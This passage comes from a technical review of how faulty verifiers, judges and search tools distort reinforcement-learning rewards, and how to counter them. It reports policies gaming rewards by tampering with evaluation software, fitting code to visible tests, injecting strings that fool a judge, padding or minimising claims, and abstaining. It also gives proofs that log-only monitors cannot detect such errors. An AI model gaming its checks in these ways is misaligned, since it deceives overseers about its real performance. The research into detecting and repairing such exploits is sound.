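The log-odds start at log(1/99), or about −4.6, and reach zero when the two kinds are equally common. That takes 4.6 / 0.15, or about 31 units of time. The number of training steps in one unit depends on the learning rate.

| Time | Share of the wrong kind | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.802 |
| 10 | 4.3% | 0.806 |
| 20 | 16.9% | 0.825 |
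| 30 | 47.6% | 0.871 |
| 40 | 80.3% | 0.920 |
| 60 | 98.8% | 0.948 |

The reward rises throughout, while accuracy falls from 99% to about 1%. A developer who watched only the reward would see a successful run.

Real training can be slower at the start. With an ordinary gradient and a separate weight for each kind of answer, the log-odds would at first grow by only 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.15, or about 0.003 per unit, because the policy rarely writes the wrong kind of answer and so has few chances to learn from it. With eight answers per prompt, the wrong kind would appear in about 8% of groups.

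A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, can stop the growth. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the log-odds settle $0.15/\beta$ above their starting value. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the wrong kind stops at about 4%. If $\beta$ is 0.001, the limit is too high to offer practical protection.

If both kinds earned the same average reward, these updates would leave their ratio unchanged. Li, Pandey and Chen describe such training as a filter that removes rejected answers but keeps the original mix of accepted ones. An ordinary gradient does not always preserve that mix.

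### When accepted errors grow without earning more

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call accepted errors. Correct answers and accepted errors both earn a reward of 1. This model does not cover the example above, because the judge in that example rejects some correct answers.

Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The policy is then correct with probability $p(1-q)$. Training always raises $p$ in this model, but correctness falls whenever

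$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. For example, if $p$ rises from 60% to 64% while $q$ rises from 30% to 36%, the reward goes up and the share of correct answers drops from 42% to 41%.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the policy's weights link three groups of answers: correct answers ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected answers ($N$). For each group, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the log of the group's probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that group more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that $q$ grows exactly when

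$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones. The second term, hack bias, arises because accepted errors are also rewarded, which shifts each update towards them. It is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so growth in $q$ can lead to further growth.

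At the same verifier error rate, the share of errors among accepted answers can grow or shrink. Suppose a policy has a single weight that controls how many citations an answer contains, and that rejected answers average none, correct answers one and accepted errors two. The leakage is (2 − 1) × (1 − 0) = 1 and the bias is $q$, so the share of errors grows however small it is, because training teaches the policy to cite more and accepted errors contain the most citations. If accepted errors averaged only half a citation, the sum of the two terms would be $-0.5 + 0.25q$, and their share would shrink. With a separate weight for each group, the sum is $-1 + 2q$, so the share of errors grows only once they make up more than half of the accepted answers.

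In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of errors among accepted answers. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

### Why the training record cannot reveal them

Moya and colleagues prove that the logs alone are not enough for a developer to find accepted errors, even if the logs contain every prompt, answer, reward, probability and gradient.

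The proof compares a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. Training uses the verifier's rewards, not the answers' actual correctness, so both cases produce the same rewards, updates and logs. Any monitor that reads only the logs will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

The outdated profile from Cabo Verde shows why. If Correia e Silva had stayed in office after June 2026, the judge would have found the same 2025 profile and rewarded the same answers. The logs would be the same whether or not he had stayed, but the rewarded answer would be right only if he had.

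Even when some accepted answers are known to be wrong, a monitor cannot reliably identify them from the logs. The logs are consistent with any given accepted answer being correct and with it being wrong, so the monitor must be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. Automatic repair is unreliable for the same reason, since an update that suppresses errors in one case may suppress correct answers in the other. A KL penalty cannot guarantee a repair either, because it uses only the policy and the verifier.

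These results apply only to guarantees based on the record alone. Knowing about the change of government and applying a rule that treats copying a published solution as cheating both depend on information from outside the record. Monitors with such information can work, as one case below shows.

### Correction from audited labels

Moya and colleagues propose to supply the missing information through audits, which establish whether an accepted answer is really correct. The obvious correction is to push down the probability of the errors that the audits find. But accepted errors and correct answers often share features, so this push can reduce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate:

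$$u = -\lambda\left(I - \frac{g\,g^{\top}}{\lVert g\rVert^{2}}\right)\nabla p_H$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the verifier's reward, $\nabla p_H$ is the direction, estimated from the audits, that makes accepted errors more likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so if the correction doesn't change how fast their total probability grows, any probability the errors lose goes to correct answers. The guarantee holds if $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh the effect of the reward and the audits cover all the accepted errors the policy produces.

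In a test of the correction, Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, was trained to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The rule-based verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited during training, and 95.2% when a quarter of them were audited.

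The task suits partial auditing because the policy made the same mistake on every prompt, so auditing one copied hint also helped correct the others. But outdated pages cause separate errors about different facts, so auditing the answer on Cabo Verde may do little to correct answers about other countries. The audit also has to use a different source from the judge, since a second search could return the same profile.

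False rejections weaken the guarantee further. Moya and colleagues note that total correctness can fall even while accepted errors decline, if the correct answers that the verifier rejects disappear fast enough. The answer naming Carvalho is one of these rejected correct answers, so an audit of accepted answers would miss it.

### Errors that many prompts share

The copied hint raises the more general question of how rewards on one prompt affect answers to another. In the toy multiplication task described earlier, Li, Pandey and Chen found that training suppressed wrong answers that were accepted on only one prompt, but not a wrong answer that was accepted on every prompt.

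A simplified calculation gives the reason. Let $V$ be the average reward and $u$ the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. Where the verifier accepts it, the answer earns $1-V$ more than average. Where the verifier rejects it, the answer earns $V$ less than average. If all prompts influence one another equally, the net push on the answer is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

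With an average reward of 0.6, training reinforces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on 70% of prompts and suppresses one that it accepts on 10%. If the average reward later rises to 0.8, training starts to suppress the first answer too. The full formula weights each prompt by how often the policy gives the wrong answer there and how strongly updates on that prompt affect the others. A leak therefore matters most if the policy already tends to make that mistake on the prompts where the verifier accepts it. The formula describes only one of several influences of similar size, so it indicates the direction of that influence but does not predict the final result.

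Experiments in the toy task supported the explanation. With group-relative training on eight answers per prompt, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when the verifier accepted a different error on each prompt, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the same error on all of them. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave every prompt a separate copy of the model, so that prompts could not influence each other, the difference disappeared. But at the two highest learning rates they tried with one common optimiser, training amplified even the errors that the verifier accepted on only one prompt.

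In the case where sharing helps, a strong KL penalty lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. The penalty kept the policy near its starting point, which prevented training from suppressing the isolated errors.

Results on the toy task also suggest repairing a shared error before isolated ones. Li, Pandey and Chen started with a verifier that had both kinds and repaired one kind at a time, removing the same number of errors in each case. At a moderate learning rate, the policy ended with 99% accuracy when they repaired the shared error and 91% when they repaired the isolated ones. At a higher rate, the gap widened to the 38 points mentioned earlier. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% throughout, so the training curves would not have shown which repair was better.

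A policy could learn to name the office-holder from before the latest election and apply that habit to many countries. A search engine with an old index would reward the habit on every prompt where the office-holder has changed, though prompts with current pages would penalise it. Whether a language model generalises in this way is conjecture, because the wrong answers in the toy task were identical two-digit strings.

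### Exploits in larger training runs

Policies have also exploited verifiers in more realistic tasks. Gupta and Joshi write that researchers have audited verifiers for agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools, but have not yet studied them in training. Two reports offer some evidence on this.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone, with a verifier designed for training as well as testing. The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference. A program checks fixed fields such as identifiers, and a prompted judge compares free text. During training, a policy learned to fill text fields with code-like strings that led the judge to accept actions it should have rejected. The developers then added checks for such text.

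On 450 human-labeled runs, 99% of the runs this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language-model judge working alone. These figures come from a fixed set of runs, so they do not show how the verifier would handle text that a policy has learned to write because the verifier accepts it.

A rule-based checker can fail in a similar way if it tests only a consequence of the right answer. Gupta and Joshi summarise a study by Helff and colleagues (2026) of puzzles in which a model must find the general rule behind labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label, and policies trained with it learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The measured reward and the true reward diverged from about step 250. Helff and colleagues closed the gap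 with a verifier that also tests the answer on a relabelled copy of the puzzle, on which a memorised list fails.

The second report on agentic tasks is *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team. Brown and colleagues cite it as evidence that agentic verifiers, which can act or use tools before they judge, confuse their role and lose robustness as training optimises a policy against them. The two claims rest on different experiments, and neither shows a tool-using judge failing during reinforcement learning.

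The clearest loss of robustness involved test suites. The Qwen team trained coding agents to fix bugs and based the reward on whether the final program passed its tests. The tests could not show how the agent had found the fix. The table shows the pass rate of attempts that included certain behaviours.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
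| Retrieved a published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looked up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fitted the program to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampered with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Training should make the first two behaviours more common and the last two less common, by the same logic as in the growth example. Attempts that retrieve a solution are rare but pass 12 percentage points more often than average. These are correlations, however, and published solutions may exist mainly for easier bugs.

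In a run without further safeguards, many attempts kept passing the tests, but the share that passed without a shortcut fell sharply late in training. By the end, 37.8% of attempts on three benchmarks involved a suspicious behaviour, and only 40.2% passed without one. The team then added a monitor that searches each attempt's record for known shortcuts and reduces the reward if it finds any. Another agent periodically reviews recent attempts and adds new shortcuts to the monitor's list. With the monitor, suspicious attempts fell to 1.3% and clean passes rose to 60.5%. Because the monitor is also used to identify clean passes, a pass that relied on an unlisted shortcut would be counted as clean.

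A separate experiment trained a policy to build web pages, using a judge with access to a live browser as the reward. A planner listed clicks and other actions for testing each page, software performed them in the browser, and a prompted judge scored the recording along with the code. The experiment compared this judge with two that received only static material, such as code and screenshots. When trained with the static judges, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. With the browser-based judge, code length stayed about the same and test scores were higher. Browser testing removed this exploit because extra code does not make a button work. The result does not rule out other exploits, such as pages that behave well only under the planned actions.

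The role confusion occurred in a third experiment, in which a prompted agent assessed whole software projects. The agent sometimes inflated scores by repairing the code before judging it, running the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or arguing that a failed test did not matter. The team used the agent to select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. If it had been the reward, a policy might have learned to include easy tests for the agent to run, but this is conjecture.

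### Exploits of judges without tools

Policies have exploited judges without tools more severely than they have exploited judges with tools. A tool-using judge may share the same weaknesses, since a language model still gives the final verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. Retraining the judge on the strings it had wrongly accepted cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

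Policies find some weaknesses and miss others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A policy can learn to use an exploit that is rare at first, as in the growth example. In another study, six models first imitated recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the models began to use exploits within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

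An independent judge can reveal the problem during training. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a verifier they had fine-tuned for mathematics. At each checkpoint, they also had GPT-4o score answers to 1,000 training questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the training reward and GPT-4o's score diverged near step 450, and GPT-4o's score then dropped steeply while the training reward did not.

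A policy gains less from a judge's mistakes when the judge is more accurate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two prompted judges that scored medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76–82% of the criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B was harder to exploit, but it also credited the policy with some criteria that the panel rejected.

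### What a faulty fact-checker rewards

Search-based judges give a policy other ways to raise its score. Some of these work even if every search result is correct.

A score based on the share of supported claims favours answers that leave facts out. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in policies trained with VeriScore, a prompted fact-checker similar to SAFE. When that share was the only reward, the policy learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers.

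*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) describes the same weakness in a score for an agent's stated reasons and calls it claim minimisation. Any average over claims has this weakness if the agent chooses how many claims to make. The paper also warns that a lack of gaming proves little if the verifier's share of the total reward is too small to give the agent a reason to game it.

Rewarding a model for the number of correct facts it gives creates a different problem, because the facts need not answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. This padding resembles the irrelevant features that Arunkumar and colleagues found in explanations.

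Chen, Kulikov and colleagues countered both problems with a reward that combines the share of supported claims, the level of detail and a comparison with the original model's answer. Across six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23 percentage points and answers contained 23% more supported facts. They trained with a faster version of VeriScore and measured these results with the original, so the evaluation would miss errors that both versions share, such as counting a claim as supported because both searches find the same false page.

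A policy may also avoid penalties by making claims that the judge cannot check, if the judge, unlike SAFE, looks only for contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used such a judge to set the reward. Their prompted judge compares the whole answer with passages from up to ten web pages that they had collected for the question in advance. The reward is 0 if any passage contradicts the answer and 1 otherwise.

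The policy does not seem to have exploited this weakness much. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the policy with a separate fact-checker that counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it, so a policy that filled its answers with uncheckable claims would have done badly. The rate of incorrect claims fell by 39%, and the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The researchers stopped training if the policy lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so a longer run might have ended differently.

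On short questions, the policy learned to answer "I don't know", which no page can contradict. Its rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% when it was allowed to abstain, and its accuracy hardly changed when it had to guess. This was the intended result. But the reward alone gives "I don't know" full reward on every question, including those the policy can answer. The KL penalty, set to 0.001 for the larger model, was too weak to rule out constant abstention in the long run, if the growth example is a fair guide. Early stopping may have mattered more in preventing this.

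Claims that match common false pages could be the most serious risk, although this is conjecture. A language model learns from the web, so it already tends to write falsehoods that appear on many pages, and a search is likely to find those same pages. The policy would then meet both conditions for exploitation from the start, since it produces the error often enough and the judge accepts it. A policy with access to the judge's search engine could go further and keep only the claims that its results support. This is ordinary research when the pages are accurate, but when the top result is an outdated profile, the policy reproduces the judge's mistake every time.

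## How can wrong tool outputs be kept out of the reward?

A judge can abstain when it is unsure about an answer, so that the answer earns no reward. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built a prompted judge that does this. They tested it on fixed sets of answers and did not train a policy with it.

### Answer from memory, search or abstain

The judge reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct:

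1. It gives a verdict from memory. The system reads off the probability $p$ that the model assigned to the word "True" and calculates the uncertainty $U_1 = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is 0.06 if $p$ is 99%, 0.33 if it is 90%, and highest, at 0.69, if it is 50%.
2. If $U_1$ is no higher than a threshold $t_1$, the system keeps the verdict and does not search.
3. Otherwise it searches the web for the question, adds the titles and snippets of the top three results to the prompt, and asks the judge again. It keeps the new verdict if the new uncertainty $U_2$ is no higher than a second threshold $t_2$.
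4. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and leaves the case to a person.

The system sets the thresholds using questions with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, it counts the verdicts it would keep and how many of them are wrong, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate with 95% confidence. If 80 of 500 kept verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 16% and the upper limit is about 19%, which meets a target of 20%. The system chooses the pair that keeps the most verdicts while meeting the target.

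Badshah and colleagues used 2,000 questions from each of four collections, answers from two models, and four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In every combination, the average error rate on new questions stayed within the target. The table shows some results for a 20% target, with answers written by Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Questions | Verdicts kept, memory only | Verdicts kept, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
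| Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions | 7% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 40% | 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | PopQA | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 0% | 14% |

An error rate of 20% is high for a reward. With a target error rate of 5%, no judge kept more than 21% of its verdicts on any collection.

Search results explain only part of the gain. In a control run, the judge received the search prompt with the evidence space left empty. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B kept 5% of its verdicts when judging from memory, 57% with the empty prompt and 74% with real results. So about three quarters of the improvement came without any evidence. The paper's text gives 7% or less for the runs without search, which contradicts its table.

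Search also made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, depending on the collection. This happened most often on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, where the snippets were only partly relevant or contradicted each other. The second threshold can catch such cases, but not a page that is clear but wrong, because a judge that reads an unambiguous 2025 profile of Correia e Silva will probably become more certain.

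Search results change over time, so Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. They measured overlap as the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct pages across both lists. Overlap in the top three results was 0.30 on TriviaQA and 0.24 on HotpotQA when rank counted, and 0.47 and 0.40 when it didn't. For comparison, two lists of three that share two pages would score 0.5. With the old thresholds and the new pages, error rates stayed within every target. At the 20% target, the rate on HotpotQA was 18% both times. But most trivia questions have answers that do not change, so a new page usually gives the same fact. The test is therefore weak evidence about questions like the one on Cabo Verde.

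### Why training breaks the guarantee

The error limit holds only if new answers come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the thresholds. Badshah and colleagues state that new thresholds are needed whenever the model that writes the answers changes, and a policy in training changes at every update.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of its kept verdicts about ordinary answers, but on 90% of those about answers that repeat a popular falsehood. If $w$ is the share of the second kind, the overall error rate is

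$$0.10\,(1-w) + 0.90\,w$$

At 10% falsehoods, the error rate is 18%, which is within the target. If the judge mostly accepts the falsehoods, training makes them more common. At 30%, the error rate is 34%, even though the judge and its thresholds haven't changed.

Developers could set new thresholds during training, but each time they would need new, reliably labelled answers from the policy. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B kept 55% of its verdicts when the thresholds were set using 200 labelled answers and 74% when they were set using 1,000. Audits that correct the policy directly, as Moya and colleagues propose, need similar labels.

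Even for a fixed policy, the guarantee applies only to thresholds chosen in advance, whereas the system searches many pairs of thresholds and picks the best. A stricter version that accounts for this search kept 5% of verdicts on Natural Questions instead of 82%, although it kept almost as many as before on PopQA. Badshah and colleagues consider the stricter version far too cautious, and the measured error rates support their view.

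A low error rate also does not make a judge's verdicts useful for training. If 90% of a policy's answers are correct, a judge that confidently accepts everything has an error rate of 10%. This meets the target, but every answer in a group gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. And a judge that is confident in a wrong memory never searches, so it could reject Carvalho.

### Leaving failed calls out

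An abstention or a tool crash leaves the pipeline with an answer that has no verdict. The pipeline can treat a crash differently from a wrong answer only if the tool's status code distinguishes the two. Amazon's system once reported some failed commands as successful because a message arrived in two pieces. Yan and colleagues fixed this by accepting an exit status only from a complete message.

A retry works better if it removes the cause of the failure. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, retries in a sandbox with more processing power and memory if the first sandbox seems to have run out. A simple retry would fail again on programs that need a lot of memory, so a recognisable kind of answer would keep getting wrong rewards. Retries can also do damage, because a command that timed out may already have changed some files. Yan and colleagues therefore send each command only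 once.

If retries do not help, the pipeline can drop the attempt. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents inside existing agent software, removes attempts with explicit sandbox failures from both the advantage calculation and the update. Both steps are necessary because a failed attempt left in the calculation changes the advantages of the other attempts. In the earlier example of eight answers, if the pipeline skips the update for the timed-out answer but still counts its 0 in the group's mean, the other correct answers get an advantage of +1.29 instead of +1.15.

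Excluding tool failures from the reward is safe only if they do not depend on whether an answer is correct. Suppose a policy writes equal numbers of long and short programs. The long programs are correct 80% of the time and the short ones 70% of the time. Half the long programs time out, and none of the short ones do. The table shows the average reward for each kind of program.

| Situation | Long programs | Short programs |
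|---|---|---|
| No timeouts | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Timeouts hit correct and wrong programs equally, scored 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Timeouts hit correct and wrong programs equally, excluded | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Timeouts hit only correct programs, scored 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Timeouts hit only correct programs, excluded | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If correct and wrong programs are equally likely to time out, excluding timeouts makes training favour long programs, the better kind, whereas scoring timeouts 0 made it favour the worse kind. The policy still learns more slowly, because fewer long programs remain. Before division by the standard deviation, the push towards long programs is two thirds of what it would be without timeouts. But correct programs might time out more often than wrong ones, for instance because they check every case while wrong ones stop early. Excluding timeouts then favours the worse kind of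 program, though less strongly than scoring them 0 does.

Excluding answers when the tool fails can also let wrong answers escape a penalty. Training makes a wrong program less likely if it runs and fails its tests, but has no such effect if the program crashes the sandbox and is excluded. Crashing programs could therefore become a larger share of the policy's mistakes. A developer should record how often each kind of answer is excluded, and an audit before training can include answers designed to make the tool fail.

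The same problem arises with whole tasks. Before training, Yan and colleagues check that each task's reference patch passes the tests and an empty patch fails. The check needs few resources, and it found two tasks in SWE-bench Verified that an empty patch could pass. But they note that removing tasks changes what the policy learns from. In six pairs of training runs, the share of new tasks solved was 2.3 percentage points lower for policies trained with this check and several other changes to the grading system than for policies trained without them. The check had removed three training tasks, but the experiment cannot show which change was responsible.

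A policy can also cause a wrong reward by tampering with the files that the verifier uses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that copies only the expected outputs into a fresh sandbox and tests them there. With rule-based verifiers and Claude Opus 5 prompted to cheat, this defense cut the success rate of attacks based on published exploits from 95% to 18%, but attacks by a model that could read the verifier's code still succeeded 96% of the time.

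### Snapshots and live search

An outdated page arrives with a normal status code, so the pipeline needs some control over the pages themselves. One option is to save search results and reuse them. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, stores every search response under its query, settings and date limit. Anyone who repeats the evaluation with the same queries gets the same evidence. In training, however, a judge that puts the policy's wording into its queries would keep producing new queries, and each would go to the live web.

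A date limit does not turn a live search into a search of the past. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, compares two sets of evidence for a date $t$:

$$E_t^{\text{date}} = \{d \in S(Q, W_T) : \text{date}(d) \le t\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_t = S(Q, W_t)$$

Searching at a later time $T$ and filtering by the dates on the pages can return different results from searching at an earlier time $t$. The filter drops undated pages that already existed at time $t$. It also lets through pages that were rewritten after $t$ but kept their old date, such as a match preview that now contains the result. *ForecastGym* avoids both errors by searching at time $t$ and saving the results.

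*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering agents, measured how well a snapshot service enforced date limits. The service returned none of 1,100 items created after their limits, but a check of page contents found later or undatable material in 3 of 300 searches for research papers and 1 of 300 for code libraries. The ranking also slightly favoured papers and software packages that became well known only later. These leaks matter most for forecasts, whereas a judge that checks current facts often needs later information.

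With live search, a developer often cannot tell how old the evidence is. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* tried to detect outdated copies of ordinary public pages, but succeeded only with Anthropic's service, which reports when it fetched a page. With the other services, a wrong answer from an outdated copy looked the same as one from a misread page. Adding a random tag to the page's address made the services fetch it again, so a judge that already knows which page it needs could do this. It does not help if the search engine ranks an old page first.

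A snapshot has another advantage for group-relative training. Two answers with the same content may get rewards of 1 and 0 only because a live search returned different pages for them. With saved pages, the judge gets the same evidence for both. But a mistake in the saved pages recurs every time the prompt comes up, which makes it easier to find and repair but also, as the experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest, easier for a policy to exploit.

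How developers collect the pages can also affect whether those pages contain mistakes. Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped training questions for which they had saved fewer than three pages. They based their searches on a response already in their dataset, which an OpenAI model had written. If that response contained a common mistake, the search could well have returned pages that repeat it.

For facts that change, a sensible compromise is to put the snapshot's date in the question. If the pages date from May 2026, developers can ask the policy who was prime minister of Cabo Verde in that month. Correia e Silva is then the correct answer, and the old page is good evidence for it. Developers would still have to refresh the pages to teach the policy about later events.

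### Independent sources and a run without evidence

A second source can catch an error in the first, but the two may cover very different facts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked claims in generated biographies with VeriScore, which searches the web, and then against each person's Wikipedia article. In the second check, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for policies that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the policies changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

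Most of the claims that Wikipedia did not support were probably true. Two people labelled a sample of 300 claims, and where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. If the 97% applies to the biographies, about 97 of every 100 claims that web search supports are true. Wikipedia supports about 40 of the 100. Rewarding only claims that both sources support would therefore exclude at least 57 true claims to avoid at most three false ones.

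A better approach is to use the second source to look for contradictions, and to draw no conclusion when it doesn't address the claim. If a current government page names Carvalho and the old profile names Correia e Silva, the pipeline can withhold the reward or search again. The sources must also be independent of the policy. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a reward for customer-support agents that is based partly on replies by human staff. An agent gets credit for covering a claim from a staff reply only if the sources available to the agent confirm the claim. This removes unsupported statements from the reference. But the reward checks the agent's own claims against pages the agent retrieved, so an agent that finds an outdated page can get credit for repeating it.

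The judge can give one verdict with the search results and one on the same prompt without them. The pipeline can then check the results against a second source only when the verdicts differ, because only then did the results change the reward. This takes one more call to the judge. Badshah and colleagues used a similar prompt without results as a control to measure the benefit of search, but none of these studies used one to filter rewards. The comparison would miss the Cabo Verde error if what the judge learned in training is as outdated as the page.

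### Penalising only contradictions

How much harm a bad search can do also depends on the choice of reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a binary retrieval-augmented reward, in which only contradictions count against a response. A prompted 32-billion-parameter judge reads eight saved passages and then sets the reward. The researchers compared this with a graded reward based on VeriScore, in which a claim needs support to count.

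The first two columns of the results table give the share of wrong claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval tests chat quality, and the last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

| Policy and reward | Wrong claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
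| Qwen3-8B, graded | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, graded | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

For the larger policy, the two rewards reduced wrong claims by similar amounts. The binary reward had clearer advantages on short questions, where the policy learned to abstain, and in chat quality. Runs with the graded reward stopped at 1,000 steps because general ability was falling, while the others typically ran for 2,000.

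Further tests suggest looking only for contradictions was not enough. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy added correct statements that were less relevant to the question. When the same judge rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy learned the style the judge rated higher. Quality still fell when the VeriScore result was turned into 0 or 1. The binary reward itself also failed in one test, where the policy wrote short, uninformative answers with a KL penalty of 0.001. A penalty of 0.003 prevented this.

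The reward handles missing evidence well. If every saved page is irrelevant, no answer contradicts them, so every answer gets a reward of 1 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The judge is instructed to give full marks to information that the documents neither contain nor contradict, so true details that no page mentions don't lower the reward, but invented ones don't either.

Wrong evidence still does its full damage. The 2025 profile contradicts Carvalho, so the rewards for the Cabo Verde question stay reversed.

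Longer answers are more likely to lose their reward because of a mistaken contradiction. If the judge wrongly finds a contradiction for 2% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer with ten true claims keeps its reward 82% of the time, and one with thirty keeps it 55% of the time. This favours shorter answers even when every claim is true. After training, the larger policy's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the lost claims were wrong.

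An all-or-nothing reward can also give the model nothing to learn from. If each of eight long answers has a 5% chance of containing no error, all eight get 0 about two thirds of the time. *SEVA* (2026), which trains an agent to verify facts, reports this problem and replaces the binary reward with partial credit for each component of the output. Good reasoning with a wrong verdict then earns 0.63, while a correct verdict with poor reasoning earns 0.28. This lets the model keep learning, but the reward then depends on how well a scorer recognises good reasoning. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the binary reward as a baseline, also calls that reward's signal sparse.

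The evidence that the graded reward is easy to exploit is also limited. Amatya and colleagues retrained a policy with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. They call this reward hacking, and the reward does rise with the number of such claims. But the other policies that wrote long biographies included irrelevant claims at least as often, so the figure does not show that this reward caused them. The run also had only a tenth of the original training. None of the five methods they retrained on a common model improved factuality substantially. They did not test the binary reward, so the evidence for it still comes from the original experiments.

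### Sceptical prompts for judges

Adding a warning to a judge's prompt is much easier than training the judge on faulty tools. Brown and colleagues compared their warning about earlier reviews with three other measures, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a prompted judge with tools. The first measure made the judge cite evidence for each requirement, the second gave it written advice drawn from its past runs, and the third added a second pass that overturned rejections not backed by a specific observed failure. They tested these measures against false notes, not wrong tool outputs.

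| Measure | Correct verdicts overturned by the note | Wrong verdicts corrected by the note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Advice from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The warning helps overall only if the judge is right more than 58% of the time to begin with. If that initial share is $r$, the warning saves $0.13r$ of all verdicts and loses $0.18(1-r)$. The real benefit may be smaller, because Brown and colleagues wrote the warning and the advice knowing what kind of false note the judge would see.

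A similar warning about search results would help a judge that has better information of its own. But on the Cabo Verde question, a judge trained before the change of government would only replace the outdated profile with its own equally outdated knowledge.
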